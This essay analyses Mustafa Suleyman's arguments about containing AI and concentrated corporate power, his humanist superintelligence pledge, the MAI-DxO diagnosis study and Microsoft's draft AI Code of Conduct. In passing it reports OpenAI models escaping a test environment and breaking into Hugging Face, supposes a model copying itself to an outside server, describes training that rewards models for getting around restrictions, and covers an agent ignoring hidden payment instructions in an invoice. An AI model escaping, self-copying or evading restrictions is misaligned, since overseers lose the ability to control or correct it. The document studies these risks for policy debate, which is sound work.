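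For now, no single hyperscaler has the hold over a leading lab that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023, but the hyperscalers as a group have kept more of their power. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, and the three big marketplaces bring in 44% of its sales. Anthropic can use the competition between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to get better terms, but it would struggle without all three. They could put pressure on it without conspiring. If chips ran short, each would have the same reason to serve its own products first, and being able to switch clouds would help Anthropic much less. OpenAI is a little better protected because Oracle, its largest supplier, doesn't compete with it in frontier models.

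## Suleyman's case for containment and his warnings about concentrated power

Suleyman warned about concentrated power long before he worked for Microsoft. A few years after co-founding DeepMind, he told about a dozen technology founders and executives that AI could replace much office work and that there was little precedent for the "new forms of concentrated power" it would bring. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches, and he warned his listeners that the pitchforks were coming for them. They answered that AI would create new jobs, and went on to the next presentation. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar blame such reactions on "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from bad possibilities.

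The book is mostly about the danger that powerful technology will spread to too many people. It covers AI and synthetic biology (the design and alteration of living things). It also warns that both these technologies and attempts to control them can concentrate power.

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman's argument starts from a historical pattern in which almost every important technology, from the plough to the phone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely, with its makers losing control of it along the way. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computing, could never have predicted social media, and that Henry Ford had no way to prevent car accidents.

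AI models have followed this pattern. Wiblin interviewed Suleyman for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023, when the book came out (*Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*). Suleyman said that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the computation per token fell from about 350 billion operations to 3 or 4 billion. He noted that training costs fell much less.

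Many people can run older AI models cheaply, but only a few companies can afford to train the next generation. This helps explain why Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the new technologies to centralise and decentralise power at the same time.

They think four features make these technologies harder to contain than earlier ones. The effects are asymmetric, so one person with an engineered virus could harm millions. The technologies also undergo what the book calls hyper-evolution, improving so fast that a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. They are "omni-use", so a model that helps a chemist find a medicine could help someone else find a poison, and a ban would mean losing the medicine too. And they are increasingly autonomous, able to act without a person approving each step.

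Strong incentives keep people building them anyway. Governments fear falling behind rival countries, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers have a culture of sharing what they find. If one company stops, it loses the profit while its competitors keep developing the technology.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, as Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge. Only nine countries have them after eighty years, largely because making the material for a bomb takes expensive plants that are hard to hide. Training a frontier model also takes data centres that are expensive and hard to hide, so governments probably have a better chance of controlling it than the spread of ploughs and phones would suggest. But they would have to do it through the few companies that own those data centres.

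In the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar warn that a failure of containment could lead to engineered pandemics, automated wars and vast cyberattacks, each perhaps unlikely but bad enough to need urgent attention. To prevent them, a government might monitor every laboratory, data centre and online order of DNA, and end up monitoring everyone. Suleyman and Bhaskar regard such a surveillance state as a disaster too. They also don't think societies can give up the technology, because stagnant societies tend to collapse and the world needs new medicines and clean energy. They call the way between catastrophe and surveillance the "narrow path", and expect it to get narrower as the technology gets cheaper.

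Most of this supports the title of the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible". A later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible", which expresses a need but doesn't show that anyone can meet it. Suleyman admits that nobody yet has a plan and offers the ten steps at the end of the book as an outline of one.

### What containment means

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They want technical, social and legal measures to work together. For example, a machine that prints DNA costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. Its manufacturer could install software that blocks sequences from dangerous viruses, a law could limit sales to licensed laboratories, and biologists could refuse to work with colleagues who skip the checks. A determined criminal might get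 past one of these barriers but would struggle to get past them all.

Containment is broader than alignment, which means getting an AI model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A perfectly aligned model would do what its owner wanted even if the owner wanted something terrible. Containment is supposed to cover that case too, so it could in principle apply to Microsoft as much as to a terrorist group. But containment requires somebody to have the power to shut a technology down, and the definition doesn't specify who that should be or who could stop them from abusing it.

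### The ten steps

*AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book by Mitcham and Fuchs, goes through all ten steps. Some of the steps would restrain a large AI company, and others would work only with its help.

| Step | What Suleyman proposes | What it would mean for a large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety research | An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety | Relies on the company's researchers and models |
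| 2. Audits | Checks that safety measures work as intended | Restrains it, if the auditors are independent |
| 3. Choke points | Slower development, through limits on scarce inputs such as chips | Relies on the companies that control the inputs |
| 4. Makers | Critics who help to build the technology | Relies on the company, which has the jobs and the computing |
| 5. Businesses | Companies that combine profit with a public purpose | Restrains it only if its owners agree |
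| 6. Governments | States that build technology themselves, set standards and regulate | Restrains it |
| 7. Alliances | A treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons | Restrains it, if governments enforce the treaty |
| 8. Culture | Developers who really believe in containment | Relies on its staff and managers |
| 9. Movements | A public that demands containment | Restrains it through political and commercial pressure |
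| 10. Coherence | Measures that reinforce one another | Has no separate effect |

Government action would restrain a company like Microsoft the most, since it doesn't need the company's consent. In the book, Suleyman favours licences for the most advanced systems and higher taxes on capital. But he also doubts that governments can cope. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling faith in regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer", because governments already face declining trust, inequality and polarised politics. He relies heavily on governments even though he expects the new technologies to weaken them further.

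Audits could also restrain a large company. Suleyman told Wiblin that the law should require labs to disclose the size of their latest models, prevent models from coaching people to make weapons, and keep AI out of election campaigns. He was less sure who should inspect the labs. He preferred commercial security testers to academics, who might learn a lab's secrets and then join a competitor, because testers have a business reason to keep secrets and could still say publicly whether a company met a standard. But an auditor that depends on Microsoft for its fees would also have a business reason to be lenient, so an audit's value would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditor.

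The fourth step could weaken outside criticism. Suleyman wants critics to become practitioners because he thinks people who have built AI understand it better than people who only write about it. That is often true, but a critic who joins a lab also reports to a manager, signs a confidentiality agreement and may own shares in the company.

### Who owns the choke points

The third step depends directly on the hyperscalers. Suleyman and Bhaskar's choke points include the makers of advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing, which they say six companies dominate. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run could order Microsoft or Amazon to switch off the servers. A concentrated cloud market makes containment easier because the government would have only a few suppliers to deal with.

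But enforcing such rules would also make the suppliers more powerful. A cloud company would have to find out who its customers were and what they were training, so it would learn more about rival labs than it does now. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would also strengthen the suppliers, because businesses that run free models on their own machines would have to rent models instead, quite possibly through Foundry or Bedrock.

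Suleyman has answered a version of this charge, about free models. He told Wiblin that labs shouldn't keep publishing the weights of every new generation of models, because this would eventually give small groups and even individuals the power of states. He didn't object to the free models of 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2. He acknowledged that the argument suited him, since he had raised a lot of money to build his own models, and called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He said he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too.

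That reasonably answers the suspicion that he was arguing in bad faith, because a self-serving argument can still be correct. But it doesn't answer the charge that his policy would concentrate power. He doesn't seem to have replied to the same charge about cloud companies, a charge that has applied to his own employer since he joined Microsoft.

Choke points may also be weaker than they look. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Nvidia offered Chinese customers a slower version, the H800. Suleyman guessed that this slowed Chinese labs by 30% to 50%, because they could buy 50% more of the slower chips and link them together. The restriction could therefore increase the number of chips Nvidia sold. Suleyman expected that losing access to the next generation of chips entirely would slow China much more.

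### Companies with the power of states

A chapter on the future of nations in Suleyman's book discusses corporate power. According to survival8 (2026), a blog that summarises the chapter, it compares modern companies with the British East India Company, a private corporation that ruled large parts of India and commanded armies. The modern examples are Apple and Google, whose services are central to daily life. The book also cites Samsung, whose revenue it puts at up to a fifth of the South Korean economy.

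Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to strengthen such companies through compounding returns. The company with the best model attracts the most customers, spends their money on more chips, and uses the chips to train a better model. After enough rounds, its competitors may never catch up. In the book, they predict that the coming wave will "create vast new enterprises" and support authoritarian governments, while also helping small groups live outside traditional society.

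Advantages do not always compound. Microsoft fell behind despite its money and its access to OpenAI's models. The hyperscalers' position is more secure because they can profit from whichever lab is ahead, as Microsoft does by selling both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The chapter is mainly about the risk of a single company pulling away from the rest, but a few companies that each own part of the others' suppliers and rivals could together hold as much power, even if none of them pulled away.

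None of the ten steps would directly limit how big a company can get, how many labs it can invest in or how much of the world's computing power it can own. Governments could set such limits under the sixth step, and voters could demand them under the ninth. But under the fifth step, the one aimed specifically at companies, they would write a public purpose into their own structure.

Suleyman's priorities help to explain this. He told Wiblin that the "primary threat" to the nation-state was the proliferation of power. He called centralised power a different but "equally bad" threat because it could lead to authoritarianism. If the two are equally bad, the book's concrete proposals are lopsided, since most are designed to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

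### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Suleyman had already tried to put the fifth step into practice. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. They later proposed to turn DeepMind into what Suleyman calls a "global interest company". He described it to Wiblin as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form with no shareholders that is common among charities. It would have had a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, and a charter committing it to develop AI ethically and safely. It could also have spent much of its income on science and social projects.

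In March 2019, after two years of work by Suleyman and others, Google announced an outside council to advise it on sensitive technology. The council had no legal power to block a project and would have seen only what Google chose to show it. Critics objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members came under pressure to leave, some did, and Google abolished the council less than two weeks after announcing it.

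Suleyman says that what happened to the council ended DeepMind's hopes of independence, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, feared that a global interest company would go the same way and "got cold feet". He had spent much of his ten years at DeepMind trying to bring outsiders into its governance, and he told Wiblin that "power doesn't want that".

According to The Verge Today, which draws on a May 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Parmy Olson, DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, and had suggested a non-profit legal structure. But Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research.

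The talks did not end until April 2021, two years after the council collapsed, so the collapse was probably not the only reason they ended. Suleyman had also left DeepMind by then. According to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*, he went on leave in 2019 after allegations about his aggressive management style, later apologised, and took a policy job at Google.

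Google kept control of DeepMind. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI research group. Since a leadership change in August 2026, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has reported directly to Google's chief executive. Employees see this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

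Another condition of the sale seems to have failed. Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg, had sold the company on the understanding that this would not happen.

DeepMind was in a much weaker position than OpenAI or Anthropic is today. Google owned all of it and paid its bills, so the founders were asking their employer to give up control and could offer little in return except to stay in their jobs. OpenAI had plenty to offer Microsoft in return for its consent to the 2025 restructuring. A lab that wants to check its owner probably has to get enforceable rights before it sells, because afterwards it can't force the owner to grant them. Anthropic's limits on Amazon's votes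 protect it more than anything DeepMind had. In his fifth step, Suleyman asks companies that already own their labs outright for what Google refused to give DeepMind.

### Reviews and objections

The book sold well, and several British newspapers and magazines named it a book of the year. The paperback opens with pages of praise, some of it from people with a large stake in AI, such as Suleyman's Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

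Mitcham and Fuchs found the case that containment is impossible much more convincing than the proposals for achieving it, many of which they called naive. They particularly criticised the comparison with the Apollo programme, borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between landing on the moon and ending poverty. Everyone could agree on what a moon landing was and see whether it had worked, but people disagree about what safe AI would be, and many gain from leaving the problem unsolved. The comparison still works for some narrower tasks where money and engineers would clearly help, such as finding out whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities.

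Mitcham and Fuchs also asked who would carry out the plan. Suleyman writes constantly about what "we" must do, but admits that no "functional 'we'" exists and proposes to build one. They doubted that the European Union, the United States or any international body could take on that role, and suggested that Suleyman might be guilty of pessimism aversion himself. They took his proposals for regulation and treaties more seriously than the rest, noting that European and American lawmakers had begun to act.

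The idea of pessimism aversion also makes the book's argument harder to test, because anyone who doubts the dangers can seem to suffer from it. Suleyman describes a seminar where a professor claimed that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people" with a homemade disease. The other guests replied that such diseases must be difficult to make and that there must be ways to control the equipment. Suleyman attributes their replies to fear, but at least some of the replies could be right. He says elsewhere in the book that he would love someone to prove him wrong.

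Wiblin pressed Suleyman on his own conduct. The book calls for ways to slow AI down, yet in September 2023 Inflection had 6,000 H100 chips running and expected to have 22,000 by December, which would have made it one of the industry's biggest users of computing power. Suleyman said that the incentives to build such models were overwhelming, that the models were no less likely to be built if he stayed out, and that taking part gave him a say in the rules. Inflection was one of seven companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July.

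Suleyman may well have been right about Inflection, which had about 40 employees at the time. But every lab can give the same answer, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The answer is also a much weaker excuse for Microsoft, which could slow the whole industry by cutting its spending.

### What Suleyman has said since joining Microsoft

Even before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman tended to see the hyperscalers as part of the solution. In the Wiblin interview, six months before he joined, he named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies that could ban the use of AI in election campaigns through their terms of service.

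His main worry then changed. In 2023 he told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had been a distraction in policy debates, that Inflection wasn't trying to build it, and that misuse by people was the more urgent danger. In December 2025, when he was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team, he told Bloomberg (2025) that it was "very uncertain" how people would contain a system so much more powerful than themselves, and that he wanted a humanist kind that would always be on their side. AI has advanced enormously since 2023, so a change in his views is unsurprising. But the danger he now stresses comes from the AI itself, and a company that keeps its AI under control can present itself as the solution.

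He also promised in that interview to stop development if a system threatened humanity. Asked about Microsoft's reputation, he said the company had earned it by being careful. Open Magazine reports that around the same time, he told the Moonshots podcast that competing at the frontier would cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade. Only a handful of companies could pay that much, but he was describing the cost of competing, not warning about how few companies would remain.

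In September 2026, the month Microsoft AI published its draft code of conduct, Suleyman warned that AI with its own objectives and resources could become a "new silicon species". Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports his argument that such systems could become hard to control if companies treated them as conscious beings with rights. He was criticising AI companies for their beliefs about AI, not for their size or their stakes in each other.

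Suleyman's conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had praised *The Coming Wave*, came out on 18 November 2026 in an issue on abundance and scarcity. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), on a website that Microsoft runs, introduces the conversation as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to make sense of. The introduction doesn't mention who would own that intelligence.

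Suleyman doesn't appear to have publicly named Microsoft, or its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of the problem of concentrated power. Executives seldom criticise their employers in public, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. His boss, Nadella, came closer to the subject in June 2026, when he warned about a handful of technology giants.

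## The promise of superintelligence under human control

On 6 November 2025, nine days after a new contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence and published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He complained that the question "what kind of AI does the world really want?" got too little attention. His answer was AI that is extremely capable but stays within limits that people set.

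### What makes a superintelligence "humanist"

Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He wants systems that are designed around a problem, such as diagnosing disease, and that "tend towards the domain specific". He contrasts them with an unbounded, highly autonomous system that aims to beat people at everything.

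Specialising could make a system safer. Suppose a hospital has an AI with extensive knowledge of disease but none of banking or computer security. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could still harm patients, but it would have a hard time stealing money or copying itself to another company's servers. Doctors could also check its diagnoses against what later happened to the patients. Suleyman thinks a series of such systems would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system that does everything.

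Limits on autonomy give a person the chance to catch a mistake before the AI acts on it, but they also slow the AI down. If an agent has to wait for approval at each of 200 steps, its owner loses much of the benefit, and a competitor that drops the approvals will seem to have the better product. Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe superintelligence might be able to move faster, and he writes that companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve the problem.

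His wording leaves Microsoft a lot of discretion. "Tend towards" allows exceptions, and he promises "real restrictions on autonomy" without naming any. He gives three examples of what he wants to build. One is a cheap AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which is a very general product rather than a specialised one. The others are in medicine and clean energy, and the energy work alone would range from battery materials to power grids and fusion.

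Suleyman also puts people ahead of faster innovation, which he explains as "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", but also that Microsoft had to find ways to build humanist superintelligence and accelerate at the same time. This order of priority matters only when the two goals conflict. If testers want another month with a model and a rival is launching next week, Suleyman's order implies waiting, but he doesn't say who could insist on the delay.

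In the essay, Suleyman uses "contain" to mean secure and control, and "align" to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them. He writes that a system that keeps improving itself would have to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every lab, start-up and government would have to take part. He acknowledges that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer" to how anyone could do this, and he invites readers to correct him.

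That is an odd admission from the head of a new superintelligence team, and it makes his whole case depend on the limits. If nobody knows how to contain a general system that improves itself, the sensible choice is to build narrower systems, which works as long as they stay narrow. Suleyman isn't consistent about how much safer his approach would be. He describes AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", but later in the same paragraph he only hopes that the approach "can avoid some of the risks".

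Suleyman also rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. That is a fair reading, since his essay ends with a recruitment pitch and news of a new computing cluster. Suleyman mentions market power only in passing. He lists "the structure of the market", alongside recruitment and security, among the obstacles to getting AI's benefits without its dangers, but doesn't explain what is wrong with that structure.

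### The medical example

Suleyman's main evidence for specialised superintelligence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases for doctors to test themselves on. Suleyman reports that MAI-DxO solved 85% of them, while doctors "max out at about 20%".

Microsoft's researchers described the experiment in June 2025. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises. The AI began with a few lines about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price. A second model had the full case file and revealed results only on request. Another model compared the AI's final diagnosis with the published answer. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain tried some of the same exercises and averaged 20% correct, so "max out" is misleading.

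MAI-DxO is software that makes a general-purpose model play a panel of five doctors, who list possible illnesses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the reasoning. It did best with OpenAI's o3. On one setting it scored 80% and spent about 20% less on tests than human doctors. It reached 85.5% only on a much more expensive setting. Suleyman cites the 85.5% score alongside the claim that doctors need more expensive tests, but that claim holds only against the cheaper setting.

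The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. They worked without colleagues, reference books, search engines or AI, and they were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Journals choose unusual cases, so the experiment can't show how often MAI-DxO would order needless tests for people who are healthy or have ordinary illnesses. Some of the older cases may also have been in o3's training data, though the researchers set the newest ones aside as a check. Even so, the AI solved about four times as many very hard cases as the doctors, and models have improved a great deal since.

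MAI-DxO is a much less convincing example of AI that is specific to one field. Without the panel of imaginary doctors, o3 scored about 79%, so nearly all the diagnostic skill came from a general model made by Microsoft's partner, OpenAI, that could also write software and answer questions about chemistry. MAI-DxO restricts what a hospital would do with o3, but anyone who holds the model itself can remove the restrictions, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models. The safety that Suleyman expects from specialisation therefore depends on what else people can do with the underlying general model.

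### What Microsoft AI has built since

At the 2026 Build conference, Suleyman told developers that the philosophy of putting humanity first "shapes everything that we do", TechRadar reports. He also said he wanted to keep them "building at the absolute frontier". The models he announced reflect the second aim more clearly than the first.

Microsoft AI's reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, is general-purpose. The division advertises it for "the complex problems that matter most" and highlights its results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well models fix and extend real software. None of the division's other latest models is for medicine or energy. One of them, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, can work as an agent, and Microsoft has built it into its tools for programmers.

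Microsoft AI's home page presents this catalogue under the words "Humanist Superintelligence", along with praise from customers. An executive at the advertising company WPP, for example, likes how accurately an image model renders text. These products are useful to businesses, but they aren't superintelligent, and it isn't obvious what makes them more humanist than a competitor's.

Microsoft could reasonably reply that it needs a good general model first. MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's model, and a medical system built entirely by Microsoft would need a similar one. General models also bring in money and reduce what Microsoft pays its partners. But every improvement to the general model brings it closer to the unbounded system that Suleyman warned about, and putting specialised products on top doesn't change that. Because MAI-Thinking-1 is well behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft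 probably hasn't yet had to give up much capability to keep control of it.

### The promise to stop

Suleyman made his best-known pledge a month after the essay. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reported on 11 December that he had promised in an interview that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". He thought everyone should agree with this, but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry".

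The position wasn't really new, since Microsoft and fifteen other companies had already made a similar promise in Seoul, tied to thresholds. Suleyman's version is easier to understand, but it has no threshold. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server once in 10,000 test runs, a cautious person would say that it has the potential to run away. But a team that had spent a year and $2 billion on the model might call the behaviour a bug, train the model to stop, and carry on.

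In his essay, Suleyman asks "Who makes that assessment?" about whether people are sure they won't lose control, but he doesn't answer. The "we" in his pledge is Microsoft, so presumably he and his team would judge first, and Nadella and the board would have the final say. All of them would be judging their own project, with a lot of money at stake. Suleyman might well be willing to stop, but he could leave the company, or his superiors could overrule him. He made the promise in an interview, so no one outside Microsoft could enforce it as a contract.

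Outsiders would find it hard even to learn whether he had kept his promise. If Microsoft continued with a dangerous model, they would see only the finished product, perhaps months later. To check, they would need to follow the training, read internal test results and accident reports, and be free to publish their findings without Microsoft's permission.

Nadella has supported something close to this. On 13 September 2026 he endorsed "embedded evaluators" (independent testers who work inside an AI company) and "deliberate pacing" (developers slowing down when safety work needs more time). The Chinese business site Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) compares his statement with an essay that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic close to that of an employee, including access to its training process and unusual incidents.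 Evaluators with the same access to Microsoft's superintelligence team could test Suleyman's pledge, but they could only report a problem. Microsoft would still decide whether to stop.

The pledge also covers only the systems Microsoft develops. Suleyman did not promise to stop supplying chips to a partner that built a system that could escape human control, although Microsoft could do more to stop OpenAI or Anthropic than almost any other company could.

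### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI turned Suleyman's general promises into rules for its models in the draft Code of Conduct it published on 14 September 2026. It cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not specifically mention this incident. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the work took five or six months, so Microsoft had started on the draft before July.

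In the draft, Microsoft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within ten years. It calls containing, controlling and aligning them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). According to Huxiu, Microsoft also refuses to pursue an all-purpose superintelligence that could get around safety limits, and will accept less generality, autonomy or capability if control requires it. Suleyman's essay had been vaguer about what Microsoft would give up.

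#### Who outranks whom

The Code takes priority over the policies of "operators", which take priority over the preferences of users (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on MAI models.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant and tells it to discuss only travel. If a customer asks for help with a tax return, the assistant should decline, because the operator outranks the user. If the travel company then tells it to hide some of its actions from an auditor, it should refuse, because the Code outranks the operator. This ranking governs only how the model behaves. Laws and contracts still apply, and the travel company is responsible for using the model properly.

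#### Shutdown, concealment and stopping conditions

The most specific rules are about agents. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it may not disguise the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning, and Reuters reports that they have to communicate in ways people can understand. People need to know what an agent is doing to judge when to switch it off.

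An agent that works by itself also needs a stopping condition that people have agreed in advance. Imagine that a company asks one to process 3,000 supplier invoices by six o'clock on Friday. Under the rules that Hennis describes, it would work roughly like this:

- It gets access to the invoices but not to the payroll, because it should have only the privileges it needs.
- It tells a person before it makes a lasting change, such as setting up a task that will run every night.
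- If an invoice contains hidden text telling it to pay a different bank account, it ignores the text. Files, web pages and other AI systems have no authority over it by default.
- At six on Friday it stops, even if 200 invoices remain, and it can't start again until someone authorises it.

If the agent can finish the job only by seriously violating the Code, it has to leave the job unfinished. This rule addresses a weakness in training. Developers usually reward a model for completing tasks, so it can learn to get around obstacles, including deliberate restrictions. Microsoft wants its models to count a task completed that way as a failure.

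The Code also bans some behavior regardless of what an operator wants. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models may not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, or generate violent or sexually explicit content. They should avoid flattering users or making them emotionally dependent, and should help lonely users find other people. It will be hard to apply that rule to the AI companion in Suleyman's essay, which is supposed to make people feel supported and presumably has to keep them using it.

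#### A draft for future models

Microsoft wasn't using the Code to train its models when it published the draft, which it planned to revise towards the end of 2026. It calls the Code a "north star" and says the document doesn't guarantee how its current models behave. MAI-Thinking-1 might follow many of the rules anyway, but the Code's existence isn't a reason to assume so.

Training a model on a written rule doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule. Developers teach rules partly through examples, and a model may follow them in similar situations but break them elsewhere. Hennis, who writes for a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, recommends treating the Code as evidence rather than as a control. He likes that some of it is specific enough to test. A customer could give an agent a stopping condition and see whether it stops, which is a much better check than relying on Microsoft's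 assurances. He also notes that the Code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

Reece (2026), a software developer, welcomed the draft on his blog while he was still reading it. He liked that Microsoft rejected the idea of AI as a future peer of humanity, and quoted the draft's opening premise that "people matter more than AI".

The same premise is behind Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic over model welfare, the idea that people may owe AI models some moral consideration. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status and has taken some precautions on their behalf. Suleyman thinks the idea is baseless, and dangerous because people who believe a model can suffer may hesitate to switch it off. The draft Code therefore says AI should not imitate consciousness.

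### Which humans are in control

Suleyman writes about keeping "humanity" in control, but humanity as a whole can't give a model instructions. Under the Code, control belongs first to the people at Microsoft who write it, then to operators, then to users. Many people affected by an AI have no place in this order. If an employer uses an MAI model to sort job applications, the employer is the operator, its recruiters are the users, and the applicants can't instruct the model. Bans such as the one on weapons protect outsiders from some harms but don't give them any control.

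This leads to the central objection to Suleyman's promise, which is that keeping AI obedient can make the people it obeys more powerful. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI under human control takes instructions from particular people, such as a company's managers or a government's officials.
2. Powerful people normally depend on others to carry out their plans, and some of those others will refuse an outrageous order.
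3. A very capable AI could do much of the work of those others.
4. An AI that always obeys would never refuse.
5. So its controllers would lose a check on their power, and would lose more of it as the AI became more capable.

Today, a chief executive who wants to hide large losses from investors needs help from accountants, who may resign or call the regulator. If AI agents did the accounts and simply obeyed, the chief executive would not need the accountants. A president who wanted to cancel an election would have a similar advantage if obedient AI ran the voter rolls, the police databases and the government's communications.

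The first step is hard to dispute. The second is true often enough to matter, although plenty of people obey outrageous orders. The third is a prediction, but Microsoft can't easily reject it, because it has predicted that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade.

The fourth step is the weakest, because Microsoft isn't planning to make its models completely obedient. A model that follows the Code would refuse an operator who asked for a biological weapon or a cyberattack. But these refusals restrain Microsoft's customers far more than Microsoft, which writes the Code and trains the models. The models aren't allowed to resist correction, so if Microsoft removed one of the bans and retrained a model, the model would have to accept the change.

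Letting people stop an AI is also very different from having it do whatever they ask. An AI that always allowed its owner to switch it off but refused to help rig an election would be safe and not much use to a dictator. The objection applies mainly to following orders, because a right to switch the AI off adds little to its owner's power unless other people depend on the AI and the owner can threaten to take it away.

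Anthropic attempts this combination in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude is supposed to refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, and to refuse smaller contributions to illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic compares this with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude has to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them. Claude may refuse to take part, but it may not resist if Anthropic decides to stop or retrain it.

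Anthropic's rule restores some of the check that disappears in the fourth step. But Anthropic can rewrite the rule, and the constitution covers its main public models, not every model it might train for a special purpose. A few people who controlled the training could produce a version of Claude without the rule. The rule would still make abuse harder, because they would have to train a new model and hide the work from their colleagues.

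In Microsoft's Code, a rule against helping anyone gain illegitimate power would automatically bind operators and users, because the Code takes priority over their instructions. To restrain Microsoft as well, the rule would have to apply expressly to instructions from the company's own leaders and staff. The revised version is the one to check for such a rule and for its application to Microsoft, because the company intends to use that version to develop its models.

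Such a rule would work best against dramatic abuses like a coup or a rigged election. It would do much less to limit the power Microsoft and Amazon gain from their partnerships. When Microsoft negotiates a licence to OpenAI's models or puts Copilot into Office, it is doing ordinary business, and a competition authority might need years to decide whether a deal went too far. A model that refused to help with any contract that could make a big company bigger would be useless to most customers.

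OpenAI argues for giving models less discretion. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its Model Spec (its published rules for their behaviour) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if some people dislike the result in a particular case. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal by themselves. It gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. Another reason is practical, because a model that wrongly decides that a government is illegitimate may make that mistake in millions of conversations at once, while a human official who makes it is only one person.

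### Control first, sharing later

The best reply to the objection is that an AI nobody can control would be worse than one that the wrong people control. People have removed bad governments and broken up companies, sometimes after terrible harm. They couldn't do the same to a system that was more capable than they were and prevented them from stopping it. People also need to be able to control a system before they can share control of it. Even an excellent law on who may command a superintelligence would achieve nothing if nobody could control the system.

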